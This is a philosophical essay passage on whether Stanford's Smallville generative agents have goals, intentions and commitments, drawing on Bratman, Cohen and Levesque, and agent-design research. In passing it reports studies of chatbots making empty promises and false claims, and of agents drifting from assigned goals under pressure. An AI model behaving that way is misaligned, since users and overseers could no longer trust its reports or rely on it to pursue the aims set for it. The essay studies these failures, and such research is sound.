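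The reply is good, but it shows only that the agents have goals in this undemanding sense. Simple rules steadily direct the ghosts in Pac-Man towards the player, and few people think the ghosts want to catch him. Slides for a course at Sorbonne Université attribute an intermediate position to the philosopher Patrick Butlin. He accepts that many language agents are genuine agents, but holds that a desire needs a much richer functional role than merely representing a goal, and that existing language agents probably lack it. On this view, Isabella's agent could pursue the goal of holding a party without desiring it.

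Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the role-play account. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that sophisticated models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They object to arguments that start from low-level computational details, calling this the "Just an X" fallacy. "It is just predicting the next word" would be an example, since one could also say that a brain is just passing on electrical signals. They are right that describing the mechanism doesn't by itself rule out a mind.

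Even so, their thesis wouldn't make the party Isabella's goal. If the model has desires of its own, it might write Isabella's lines because it wants to be helpful or to complete a story well, much as novelists often give their characters aims they don't have themselves.

### Swapping the model and editing the file

One way to find out who could have the goal is to change one part of the system at a time. Park and colleagues report no such experiments, but their description of the program makes it fairly clear what would happen.

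If someone replaced gpt-3.5-turbo with another model of similar ability on the night of 13 February and left all the files unchanged, the program would still retrieve the same records about the party on Valentine's Day. The new model would write a plan that included the party, and guests would arrive at 5 pm. If the goal had belonged to the old model, it should have disappeared with that model, but the preparations would continue as before.

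If someone edited Isabella's file overnight, replacing every mention of the party with a plan to close the cafe and paint at home, her figure would get out its brushes in the morning. This would happen even though the same model had written all her party invitations. Maria's file would still contain her invitation, so at 5 pm she might be standing outside a locked cafe. If she asked Isabella what happened, the model would have to make up an answer.

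To stop the party, the editor would probably have to delete more than the phrase that the researchers planted. By the evening of the 13th, the file also holds records of invitations and decorations, which the program could still retrieve. People can also keep an aim after forgetting how it began. Someone may be determined to learn Italian without remembering what first gave her the idea.

These two cases count against the idea that the model has the goal, but they don't settle whether the language agent or the character has it. Hamlet still wants revenge if a theatre recasts him halfway through the run, but not if the playwright changes the script so that he forgives his uncle. Someone who thinks only the character wants a party would therefore expect the same two results.

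A Smallville agent's plans could affect people outside the story, unlike Hamlet's wish for revenge, which never endangers anyone in the audience. If an engineer connected Isabella's file, the model and the program to a real email account, real people would receive invitations, and some might buy flowers. The character can't send email, and the model does nothing until a program runs it, so the obvious thing to hold responsible for the invitations is the whole system, which is the language agent. Shanahan and his co-authors similarly argue that a system that only role-plays an instinct for survival could do as much harm as a person who has one.

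Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar division for chatbots. They tend to think that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, whereas questions about dispositions to act concern the chatbot built on it. In Smallville, any understanding of what a party is would then be mainly in gpt-3.5-turbo, and any disposition to hold one would be in Isabella's agent. The Blockhead objection remains relevant even if the language agent has the goal, because the agent's internal workings may affect whether its disposition counts as a desire.

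### How stable are a model's own preferences?

The role-play account would be less convincing if models brought steady preferences of their own to every part they played. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) looked for such preferences in three Anthropic models. They were interested in AI welfare and wanted to know whether a model's choices match what it says it likes.

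The researchers first asked each model hundreds of times what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, kept returning to consciousness and understanding. The researchers then built a virtual environment of four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. The model could move between rooms, read letters or wait. The researchers told it nothing about itself except that it was an AI agent reading letters.

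In some sessions the model could choose freely. In others, after four letters, it had to pay 20 coins to enter the room with its favourite topics but only 2 to enter the room with criticism. In a third set, it earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. Each figure in the table is the average share of letters that a model read from its favourite room over ten sessions. We would expect about 25% from a model with no preference.

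| Model | Free choice | Favourite room costs most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 behaved most like someone with a preference, since it still favoured its own topics when they cost ten times as much as the criticism. Sonnet 4 had a stronger preference when the choice was free, but largely abandoned it once coins were involved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hardly any preference to begin with. When criticism paid best, it kept walking in and out of the criticism room and collected 1,150 coins on average.

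The coins make these results harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung never told the models what coins were for, so a model had no particular reason to save or collect them. A model that pursued coins may have had weak preferences, or it may have written what a character in a game with coins would do.

Sonnet 4 also sometimes said it would visit another room and then kept reading where it was. Smallville's program makes such mismatches less likely because it turns the actions the model writes into movements of the figure. Some of the agreement between an agent's plans and its actions therefore comes from the program rather than from the steadiness of the agent's aims.

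In a second experiment, the researchers gave the three Claude models and one open model a questionnaire with 42 statements about matters such as purpose in life and self-acceptance. Total scores range from 42 to 294, with higher scores indicating greater wellbeing. The researchers then repeated the questionnaire with changes that should have made no difference. Opus 4 averaged 178 at first, but 204 when they asked it to put its answer in a code block. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 210 to 253 when it first rated an unrelated dialogue. Shifts this large make it hard to have much confidence in the models' answers.

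Within each version of the questionnaire, however, the answers fitted together well, which is surprising because each statement went to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the other answers. Tagliabue and Dung compare the models to a radio that jumps to a different station when someone nudges the dial. The role-play account has a natural explanation, which is that small changes in the prompt call up different, internally consistent characters.

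Opus 4's choices between rooms are harder to explain this way, since nobody had assigned it a character who likes to discuss consciousness. But Anthropic trains its models to speak as an assistant called Claude, and the preference may belong to this default character. Tagliabue and Dung say that distinguishing a report of an inner state from role-play would require independent evidence, such as measurements of a model's internal activity.

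None of these models ran Smallville, which used gpt-3.5-turbo, an older and less capable model. Still, if a request for a code block can change what a much later model reports about itself, gpt-3.5-turbo is unlikely to have kept Isabella's aim steady for two days by itself. Her aim stayed steady mostly because her file put the party back into one prompt after another.

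## The view that they derive goals but originate none

Researchers wrote the line about the party that kept reappearing in Isabella's prompts. On the third view, every final goal in Smallville likewise came from something researchers had written.

Suppose a manager asks an employee, Ben, to organise the office party. Ben chooses the caterer and hires a band that nobody had suggested. He has formed several goals, although the party wasn't his idea. If he had proposed the party because he likes parties, we would trace the goal of holding it to him as well.

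An agent derives a goal when it adds the goal as a means to one it already has, as Ben did with the band. It adopts a goal when it gets the goal from someone else, as he did with the party. It originates a goal when it starts to pursue something for its own sake and didn't get the goal from anyone else. People who hold the third view accept that the Smallville agents derive and adopt goals, but deny that they originate any.

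### Coffee cups, robots and greed

The computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno drew a similar distinction in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995). They call any object that serves a goal an "agent", even if the goal is someone else's. An empty coffee cup on a table is only an object. If a woman fills it with coffee, it becomes her agent for storing coffee, although the cup doesn't have that goal.

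If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno therefore hold that some agents, which they call autonomous, generate goals from motivations. A motivation is a desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate or adopt goals. Greed, for example, can give someone the goal of robbing a bank, though greed itself doesn't specify anything to bring about.

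They also imagine a factory robot whose motivations are achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of fitting tyres to cars. When its batteries run low, it generates the goal of recharging them, and when it is about to overheat, the goal of pausing. Nobody orders it to recharge, and recharging isn't a step in fitting tyres.

Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, explain how an agent could do this. Each motivation has a strength, which may change over time, so hunger grows while the agent goes without food. The agent also has a store of known goals, K. From this store it picks the set of goals S for which

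E(M, G, S)

is largest, where M stands for its motivations, G for its current goals, and E for the effect that achieving S would have on the motivations. Suppose hunger has strength 8 and curiosity has strength 3, and the robot can satisfy either one completely. It will look for power first and explore the corridor afterwards.

In this scheme an agent can generate a goal that isn't original, since the robot takes "recharge" from a store that somebody else may have filled. This helps answer a common complaint about Smallville, that everything the agents do comes from the human writing the model was trained on. That writing could serve as the store of known goals, and Luck and d'Inverno would then ask whether the agent has anything of its own that selects goals from it.

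The Smallville agents seem to have at least some motivations. According to his seed, John loves to help people, and according to his summary, Eddy loves to explore different musical styles. Neither phrase describes a state of affairs to bring about, and both could lead to goals, so they fit the definition of a motivation.

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) write in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* that Smallville has no explicit motivational layer, and that its agents' apparent goals emerge when the language model draws inferences from memory. Nothing in the program tracks how much John wants to help people or whether he has helped enough that day. The program doesn't track hunger either, so Eddy has dinner at 5:30 because the model predicts that a student would eat then.

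### Researchers who added needs and desires

Several groups have tried to fill this gap. In *Humanoid Agents*, Wang, Chiu and Chiu (2023) point out that most people don't plan a day well in advance and follow the plan meticulously. Someone who feels tired at 3 pm may take a nap, even if bedtime is midnight. The researchers kept the Smallville method of planning, but gave each agent an emotion, a measure of how close its relationship is with every other agent, and five basic needs: fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy.

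The program stores each need as a number from 0 to 10. The number tends to fall over time and rises by one when the model labels an activity as having satisfied the need. For hunger, 3 means the agent is slightly hungry and 0 means it is extremely hungry. The program puts the description of the need into a prompt with the rest of the day's plan, and the model either keeps the plan or changes it. An agent that is very hungry three hours before its next meal might have a snack.

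To test the effect, the researchers started agents with one need at zero and measured how much time they spent during one simulated day on activities that satisfy it. They compared this with a normal day for eight characters, including John and Eddy Lin.

| Need that started at zero | Average change in time spent on it |
|---|---|
| Health | +156% |
| Energy | +56% |
| Fullness | +35% |
| Social contact | +12% |
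| Fun | −9% |

On a normal day the agents already spent about 11 of the 18 simulated hours on things they enjoyed and nearly nine socialising, so any boredom or loneliness they started the day with probably wore off early. The averages also hide some odd results. For example, Rachel Greene, a character from the television series *Friends*, spent 45% less time eating when she started the day extremely hungry.

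The health figure should be read with some caution. In a separate check on the Lin family, the system classified 34% of activities as good for the agent's health, whereas human annotators chose 4.9%. The system mistakenly counted, for example, the medication that John handles for his customers.

Still, an agent that has a snack because its fullness is low has a goal that no human wrote for that day and no other agent suggested. It resembles the robot that recharges its batteries, so Luck and d'Inverno would presumably call it autonomous. The number makes a difference even though it reaches the model as a phrase like any other, because the phrase keeps returning and gets stronger until the agent eats. In Smallville, a sentence about wanting something doesn't depend in this way on whether the agent has got it.

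Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, gave desires a larger role. Their agent, D2A, has 11 desires, each with a target value and a current level that falls over time. The model proposes activities and picks one that should bring the levels closer to their targets. In the researchers' tests, D2A outperformed three existing agents, ReAct, BabyAGI and LLMob.

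Adding multi-step planning made D2A's results slightly worse. This may be because the agent's desires already prevent some of the mistakes that plans prevent in Smallville. Planning stopped Klaus from eating lunch three times, but an agent whose hunger falls after a meal has no reason to eat again half an hour later, even without a plan.

Mikeda and Goertzel object that D2A's desires are still text in a prompt, without persistent needs behind them. This seems a little harsh, since D2A does track levels that fall over time. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) criticizes such systems because their needs are often reactive, like hunger, and leave out the trade-offs people make between their values. *Towards Humanoid* describes an agent that instead starts from stored values and turns them into specific goals.

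The agents in *CitySim* (2025), a simulation of city life, have long-term aspirations as well as needs that can interrupt their plans. According to *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026), which describes a reimplementation, the model revises these aspirations once a month based on an agent's character, finances, recent activities, social life and earlier goals. The Smallville agents never received such a prompt, and a two-day run would have been too short for a monthly revision.

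The designers of all these systems chose the needs, the values or the occasions for setting goals. An agent may itself form the goal of getting a snack, but its designers gave it the hunger behind that goal. This gap predates language models. The classic belief-desire-intention design for software agents doesn't explain where desires come from, as Mikeda and Goertzel note. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) found no work among its selected papers on how such an agent could generate desires from its beliefs and intentions.

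### From decorating the cafe to running for mayor

Isabella's decorating is a derived goal, because the party gave her a reason to do it. But Luck and d'Inverno cite the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who observed that someone may lose track of the reason for a subgoal and come to value it as an end. For example, a man who takes up running to lose weight may still be running years later, when his weight no longer concerns him.

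Something similar could happen in Smallville. If the program stopped retrieving records of the party but kept retrieving a reflection that Isabella enjoys decorating, her agent might decorate the cafe for no occasion. That would be a new final goal, and defenders of the third view would have to explain why it doesn't count as originated. The run ended on the day of the party, so there was little chance to observe such a change.

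A guest's wish to attend the party is an adopted goal. In their 1998 paper, Luck and d'Inverno distinguish objects such as a cup, which can be used to hold coffee without being persuaded, from autonomous agents, which need persuasion or a bargain because they weigh a new goal against their own motivations. Maria and Rajiv look more like autonomous agents, since Maria's crush on Klaus gave her a reason to go and Rajiv gave his upcoming show as a reason to stay away.

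John's candidacy for mayor looks much less autonomous. In one demonstration Park and colleagues describe, John told a user posing as a reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom had agreed to vote for Sam Moore because they liked his platform. In another, John decided to run against Sam because a user, speaking as his inner voice, told him that he would.

John's agent adopted the candidacy on command, though the user offered no argument against Sam and no reason for John to want the job. A person who woke up thinking she was going to run against a neighbour she admired would wonder where the thought had come from. She might eventually decide to run, but one sentence wouldn't normally be enough to persuade her. Once John's agent had adopted the candidacy, telling his wife and son about it may have been a derived goal, since a candidate needs support.

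Klaus's reflection that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification may not introduce a new goal. Park and colleagues don't print his seed, but it probably mentioned the research. If so, the reflection gave a stronger description of an aim Klaus already had.

### Isabella's interest in literature

Isabella's interest in literature is the hardest case for the third view, because nobody asked her to acquire it. Other agents had suggested events for her party, including a Shakespearean reading session. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it and had been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community.

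If this was a real interest, it went beyond what anyone had proposed. An agent adopts a goal when it agrees to hold one reading, but if it comes to like literature, it has acquired a motivation in Luck and d'Inverno's sense. That motivation could lead it to form goals without another agent's suggestion, such as buying novels, joining a book club or getting to know Ayesha, who is writing a thesis on Shakespeare.

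Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the agents too agreeable. In this tuning, developers train the model on example requests with suitable responses, and often add a stage in which it learns from people's ratings of its answers. Going along with requests is useful in an assistant, but a character with her own tastes should sometimes refuse them.

The tendency could have produced Isabella's answer in two ways. The model may have agreed because the question invited a yes, in which case her memories of the suggestions made no difference. Or it may have accepted the suggestions when the other agents made them, and those conversations entered her file and affected later prompts. In the second case she could still have developed a new interest, just as a man who first goes to the opera because he can't say no to his wife may come to love it.

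The remark about creativity and innovation is slightly better evidence than the yes, because the question didn't ask for it. But a model might write something similar about any friendly cafe worker. Isabella's agent didn't mention literature when answering an open question about her passions, although Park and colleagues don't say when in the run they asked it.

It would have helped to ask Isabella about other subjects that nobody had suggested to her, such as geology. If she had said she was very interested in geology too, her answer about literature would mean little. Her behaviour would be better evidence, but the paper doesn't report that she picked up a book or organised a reading unprompted. On the reported evidence, agreeableness at the interview is enough to explain what she said.

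### Human goals also come from outside

People don't create their goals from nothing either. Evolution gave us hunger and an interest in sex, and parents and friends gave many of us our religion, our taste in music or our wish to become a doctor. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, no human has originated one, and the third view wouldn't distinguish the Smallville agents from us.

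Luck and d'Inverno avoid this problem by allowing an autonomous agent's motivations to be innate. Their robot can generate its own goal of recharging even though an engineer gave it the underlying motivation. Whether an agent generates its own goal depends on what happens between the outside influence and the goal.

Two sisters might take up chess because their parents love it. One plays whenever her parents tell her to and never thinks about chess otherwise. The other drops the openings she finds dull, saves up for a book of endgames and keeps playing after her parents lose interest. Both got chess from their parents, but it has become the second sister's own goal, because it persists without reminders and affects how she spends her time and money.

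So the third view needs evidence that the Smallville agents treat new ideas as the first child treats chess, as well as the observation that researchers, users or other agents supplied those ideas. John's sudden candidacy and Isabella's reluctance to refuse suggestions support this, while Rajiv's refusal is evidence against it. Two days is also a short time in which to make anything one's own, and a child who played chess only when told to on her first weekend might still come to play as the sister does.

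### What would count as an originated goal

A run in which nobody gives the agents a project would test the third view more directly. The closest existing evidence comes from a simpler agent. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model tools to list, read and write files, and told it to propose its own task whenever the user didn't provide one. The model could save notes for later runs.

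Left to itself, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that check for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues observe that such tasks are common in the data used to train models. The agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task and set itself the same task again. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted the next task but didn't save the advice, so the effect soon disappeared.

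This agent chose tasks but barely pursued longer-term aims. The result is at best a rough guide to Smallville, because the agent used a model with only about four billion parameters and had to choose what to remember, whereas Smallville's program saves every observation automatically. Nachkov and colleagues expect that training could make such agents better at working towards long-term goals.

A Smallville test would need to run for more than two days, which is now feasible. *E2SIM* (2026) describes a 60-day run of a simulation that updates its agents' goals as they interact. An evaluator found more meaningful threads of activity in it than in simulations using four simpler methods. But that result comes from one run, and a thread of activity can be meaningful whether or not the agents started it.

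Suppose that in such a run Yuriko starts a community garden. Her seed doesn't mention gardening, no user has spoken to her, and her file contains no suggestion from a neighbour. It does contain several records of children with nowhere to play and of an empty plot behind the pharmacy. A week later the garden is still in her plans, although nobody has brought it up. When someone else takes the plot, she looks for another one, and she misses a party to finish the planting.

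The third view becomes impossible to refute if it attributes the idea to the model's training because people have written a great deal about community gardens. The same could be said of any aim that can be described in English. Repeating the run is a better test. If Yuriko starts a garden in nearly every run, whatever happens to her, the aim probably comes from her seed or from the model's habits. If she starts one mainly in runs where she has seen the children and the empty plot, and drops it when an experimenter deletes the later records of her garden from her file, then the aim depends on what happened to her and on what her agent made of it, which would be good evidence that the goal began with her agent.

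## Whether the plans commit the agents to anything

The imaginary Yuriko's garden would be good evidence of a goal partly because she is committed enough to keep at it after losing her plot of land. The three views of Smallville first disagree about whether a stored plan can commit an agent in this way. If the agents really have goals, Isabella's plan should work as an intention to hold a party. If the text only portrays goals, her plan describes what a committed host would do without committing any agent to it. The view that the agents derive goals but originate none also requires some commitment, because decorating the cafe is a means to a party only for someone who has decided to have one.

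### Bratman's planning theory

People can't think everything through at every moment, because thinking takes time and the world may change before they finish. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned Bratman's theory of intention into a design for artificial agents. A major role of plans in this design is to limit how much more thinking the agent has to do.

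On this theory, plans are partial and hierarchical. An agent can decide to pick up a book at the bookstore and leave open which route to take and which credit card to use. Smaller intentions later fill in these details, and the agent has to form them in time to carry out the plan. Anna can put off looking up departure times until Friday, but if she still hasn't looked them up when the train leaves, something has gone wrong with her plan to take it.

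Plans should also be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, so that she could carry them all out if her beliefs were true. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch can't also plan to pay cash for a book, though she can still plan to buy it, since she may have a card.

This demand lets plans filter options. Anna turned down a Saturday lunch because it clashed with her train, without having to weigh lunch against seeing her brother. The filter would be useless if she rethought the trip whenever something came up, so plans must also resist reconsideration. According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Bratman, "you need a special reason" to give a plan up.

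But a plan that nothing could change would be a bad one, so Bratman and his co-authors add an override that makes an agent reconsider a plan when a sufficiently serious problem or opportunity appears. If Anna's brother is hospitalized in another city after an accident, she should reconsider her train. She shouldn't reconsider it for an ordinary lunch that clashes with it, even though she will occasionally miss a lunch she would have preferred.

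### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), approach commitment by asking when an agent may drop a goal. They build their account on the persistent goal. An agent x has p as a persistent goal if

BEL(x, ¬p) and GOAL(x, LATER p),

and x keeps this goal at least until

BEL(x, p) or BEL(x, □¬p).

Here ¬p means p is false, and □¬p means p will never be true. So Anna believes she is not yet with her brother and wants to be with him later. She keeps wanting this until she believes either that she is with him or that she never will be, and she cannot drop the goal for another reason, such as boredom.

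Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent that behaves like this "fanatically committed". Cohen and Levesque also allow a milder commitment that depends on a reason, as Anna's instrumental goal of reaching her brother's city does.

### Partial plans and their means

Smallville's daily plans are designed to be partial and hierarchical, but the program has the model fill in the details of every item on every agent's list, including brushing teeth. The model fills a gap because the item's scheduled time has arrived, whereas in Bratman's account a gap in a plan poses a problem that the agent has to solve.

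Isabella's preparations are better evidence. She gathered materials before she decorated and invited guests before the party. She found means to an end and used them in a sensible order, as means-end coherence requires.

The agents are worse at noticing when they have succeeded. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) includes among the roles of intention from Bratman's work that agents track whether their attempts are working. Eddy's plan has him compose from one to five, and he stops at five whether or not the piece is finished. Park and colleagues describe no step at which the program checks whether an activity has achieved its purpose. If Eddy finished at three, he would stop early only if the model happened to generate stopping as a reaction.

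A student who works to a timetable also stops at five but may still intend to finish the piece. Eddy's longer-term aim could remain in his summary description and lead him to compose again the next afternoon. In that case, the summary would be a better candidate for his commitment than the plan.

### A plan that the model rewrites

Most observations don't change a Smallville agent's plan, and to that extent the plan resists reconsideration. But when the agent does react to an observation, the program regenerates the rest of the agent's day, including parts unrelated to the reaction.

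The program can lose an evening appointment without the model ever considering whether to keep it, which is different from changing one's mind. Bratman's norm of stability mainly concerns when to reconsider a plan. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that planning needs another norm, plasticity, for plans that people abandon without reconsidering them. So such abandonment doesn't by itself rule out planning, but a planner who abandoned her plans this way after every conversation would get little use from them.

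Isabella talked to customers and friends throughout the 13th, and if each conversation began as a reaction, the program rewrote her plan many times that day. She still decorated the cafe and held the party on time. An agent may therefore keep its appointments even when its plan is rewritten often, if each new plan includes them again.

There are two possible explanations for why Isabella's agent stuck with the party. It may have settled the question, so that it no longer had to decide. Or the model may have decided afresh each time and always reached the same answer, because the prompt contained the line about the party and nothing that weighed against it. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when the agent has something better to do, and Park and colleagues report no case of anyone offering Isabella a better option.

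### Suggestions and conflicts

Bratman's filter removes only options that an agent can't combine with her existing plans, so Isabella's filter wasn't necessarily weak just because she seldom refused other agents' ideas for her party. When she accepted a Shakespearean reading, for example, she could still hold the Valentine's party, though she may have shown poor judgment about her own tastes.

Her filter would clearly have failed if she had agreed to more events than would fit in two hours, or to an event elsewhere at five o'clock. Park and colleagues don't report that she did either, or that any of the suggested events took place. Her agreeableness is still a bad sign, because an agent that agrees to nearly every suggestion will eventually agree to one that conflicts with its plans.

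### Tom's appointment at a doubtful party

In its interview, Tom's agent still meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, "if one is happening!" Its doubt about the party is compatible with the demand that plans fit beliefs, because the intention is conditional. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain can likewise intend to take an umbrella if it does.

Tom's answer also meets Cohen and Levesque's standard for commitment. They would require him to drop his goal if he believed that the conversation could never take place, but he only doubted that it would.

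Tom's answer is odd because his plan had so little effect on his beliefs. According to Bratman and his co-authors, an agent can usually reason from the assumption that she will do what she plans. A person who remembered arranging to talk to Isabella at her party would conclude that there was a party, even if she had forgotten the invitation. The model had the arrangement in its prompt but didn't draw this conclusion.

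Park and colleagues interviewed the agents as they were at the end of a two-day simulation. If the party was over by then, Tom's agent was still holding on to an appointment it could no longer keep. That would be stronger evidence against a persistent goal than the agent's doubts are.

### The seven who stayed away

Three of the seven invitees who stayed away cited conflicts, as a person with a prior commitment would. On Bratman's theory, that commitment would have ruled out the party. But Rajiv, the only one of the three whom the paper quotes, didn't mention anything he had to do at five that day. To find out whether an earlier plan kept him away, one would have to check his file for a plan the model wrote before the interviewer asked.

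The other four said they were interested but hadn't planned to come. If they were only interested, as Anna is when she wishes she could spend Saturday in her garden, they had made no commitment to break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival account of intention, on which intending to do something means already being on the way to doing it. These four agents didn't intend to come on that account either, because they weren't on the way to doing so.

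It would be worse if these agents had told Isabella that they would come. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study chatbots that make such promises, for example to remind a user to pay the rent tomorrow. A promise is empty if nothing in the system can carry it out. If a suitable tool exists, the promise is "anchored" only when the chatbot uses that tool, for example by creating the reminder. When the models had no tools and no information about whether they would run again, four small open models made empty promises or false claims in 45.9% of responses, and a frontier model did so in 4.4%. All five models sometimes failed to arrange things they had promised and could have arranged.

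In Smallville, the equivalent of creating the reminder would be storing a plan for five o'clock on the 14th. As Park and colleagues describe the program, an agent that accepted an invitation on the 13th had no reliable way to do this, because the prompt for the next day's plan might not mention the invitation. The agent might still attend, but nothing in the program ensured that it would.

### Forgetting and weakness of will

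People also miss parties they meant to attend. Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for remembering to carry out an intention at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) cites an estimate that failures of prospective memory make up about half of everyday memory lapses.

Their own experiment ran eight language models through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step the agent chose an ordinary activity, such as making toast, and decided whether any of its pending tasks was due. For tasks announced on an earlier day, agents in the best of eight setups acted at the right moment only 50% of the time. Agents that kept a written list of their intentions succeeded 37.5% of the time (21 of 56), compared with 44.6% (25 of 56) for agents with no such help. With so few trials, the difference may be due to chance, but writing an intention down didn't ensure that the agent acted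 on it.

In Smallville, five of the nine agents who cited no conflict came to the party. Many people miss events at a similar rate and still have intentions, so these absences don't prove that the agents have none. However, the four who expressed interest but stayed away may never have formed an intention to attend, in which case they had none to forget. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) separates maintaining an intention from realizing it in context, and forming one comes before both.

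A reminder would help to tell these cases apart. A woman who forgets to post a letter is annoyed when she finds it in her bag, and posts it the next morning. If the four agents had set off for the cafe when someone mentioned the time, that would suggest they had only forgotten. But an agreeable model might send any agent to a party after a reminder, so for comparison the researchers would also have to remind some agents who had heard about the party and shown no interest.

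Weakness of will requires more than forgetting. A weak-willed guest stays home even though she has in mind that she ought to go. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discusses a related failing, believing something that one judges one's evidence doesn't support. It warns that a model may give conflicting answers simply because the prompts differ. This applies to the four agents, who expressed interest in the party in an interview but didn't include it in their plans when given a planning prompt.

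*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measured this effect by comparing the option a model judged best with the option it took. When the model had an incentive to do wrong, it gave the wrong option a probability of 0.26 when judging and 0.44 when acting. Without the incentive, the figures were still 0.16 and 0.28. Most of the gap therefore came from the difference between judging and acting, and the incentive added only about 0.05.

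Bratman treats his requirements as demands of rationality, and people who sometimes violate them still have plans. The missed party and Tom's confusion are therefore weak evidence that the agents lack intentions. The rewriting of plans is stronger evidence, because the program is built to do it every time an agent reacts.

### Offering Klaus something better

Suppose Klaus has a stored plan to be at the party at five. At half past four he passes a poster for a five o'clock lecture on gentrification, his research topic. Does he still go to the party?

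If Klaus went to the party, that would not be enough to show commitment, since he might have preferred it to the lecture anyway. The experimenters would need a second set of runs in which his file contains the same facts about the party but no plan to attend. If he usually chooses the lecture in those runs but usually goes to the party when he has a plan, then the plan functions as an intention.

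The agent might also keep to his plan only because the model copies whatever is on the schedule. Some variations of the scenario would show whether this is the case.

| What happens at half past four | What a committed Klaus does |
|---|---|
| The lecture is at five | Goes to the party |
| The lecture is at eight | Goes to both |
| Isabella cancels the party | Drops the plan |
| Wolfgang collapses and needs help | Reconsiders, and probably misses the party |

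Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on simulated fund managers. They gave each agent a goal, such as maximising profits, and then showed it news and emails that favoured a rival goal, such as cutting emissions, without telling it to switch. They scored drift by how much less of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal than an agent under no pressure did. Investing 60% instead of 80%, for instance, gives a score of 0.2. Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. All of them drifted less when the instructions stated the goal more forcefully.

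Drift also correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models resist the original pressure better, but many still drift when they take over from an agent that has already drifted. A record of Klaus skipping other events could be enough to make him skip this one, so his file must be the same in both sets of runs except for the plan.

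The wording of the temptation also matters. In a pilot study for *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), all 13 models that answered chose three candies later over one now. All 13 switched when the prompt said they were under pressure and didn't want to wait. The paper rightly doesn't count this as a finding, because the prompt had told the models what they wanted. So Klaus's poster should announce the lecture without saying he would rather be there. A poster is also better than an invitation from Wolfgang, which an agreeable model might accept out of politeness.

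If Klaus ignored the plan whenever something better came along, it would be hard to argue that the plan was an intention. If he passed every variation, those who think the agents only portray goals could reply that a good enough portrayal of a committed person would pass too, but they would then have to explain what a real commitment does that Klaus's doesn't.

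## Whether plans and reflections cause the behaviour: the ablation study

To test whether a plan would keep Klaus from the lecture, we would need to compare what he does with and without one. Park and colleagues made a similar comparison in an ablation study, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. But they compared how the agents answered questions, not what they did in the town. They conclude that observation, planning and reflection all contribute critically to how believable the agents are.

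### Interviews with part of the memory hidden

The researchers ran the full system for two game days and then interviewed the agents. They asked 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For instance, they asked what the agent would be doing at 10 pm and what it would do if its breakfast were burning.

Each question got five answers. The full system wrote one. For three others, the researchers hid some or all of the agent's memory stream from the model: only the reflections, the reflections and plans, or everything. A crowdworker, someone paid to do small tasks online, wrote the fifth. According to Stanford HAI, the crowdworkers watched a replay of the agent's life and then answered as if they were the agent.

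Hiding memories could change an answer completely. Without access to her observations, Abigail Chen, an animator, denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel. With access, she called him an incredible person who was enthusiastic about projects involving poetry and artwork.

Another 100 people acted as judges. Each judge watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent's life and could read everything in that agent's memory stream. The judge then saw one random question from each category, with the answers from all five sources, and ranked the sources from most to least believable.

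### From rankings to ratings

A ranking shows which source a judge preferred, but not by how much, so the researchers turned the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed to match players of similar ability on Xbox Live. They treated the five sources as players and each judge's ranking as the result of a game between them.

*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) assumes that every player has a fixed skill but performs somewhat better or worse than that in any particular game. The player with the best performance wins. After each game, the system updates its estimate of each player's skill, μ, and its uncertainty about that estimate, σ. β is how much a player's performance varies from game to game.

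The chance that player A beats player B is

P = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the two ratings are equal, this is Φ(0), or 50%.

Park and colleagues don't state which β they used. The default in Lee's *TrueSkill*, a Python version of the system, is 25/6, or about 4.17. They probably kept the default settings, since new players start at 25 by default and the five published ratings average 25.3. The uncertainty σ was about 0.7 for each source. The full system scored 29.89 and the version without reflections scored 26.88, so the calculation is

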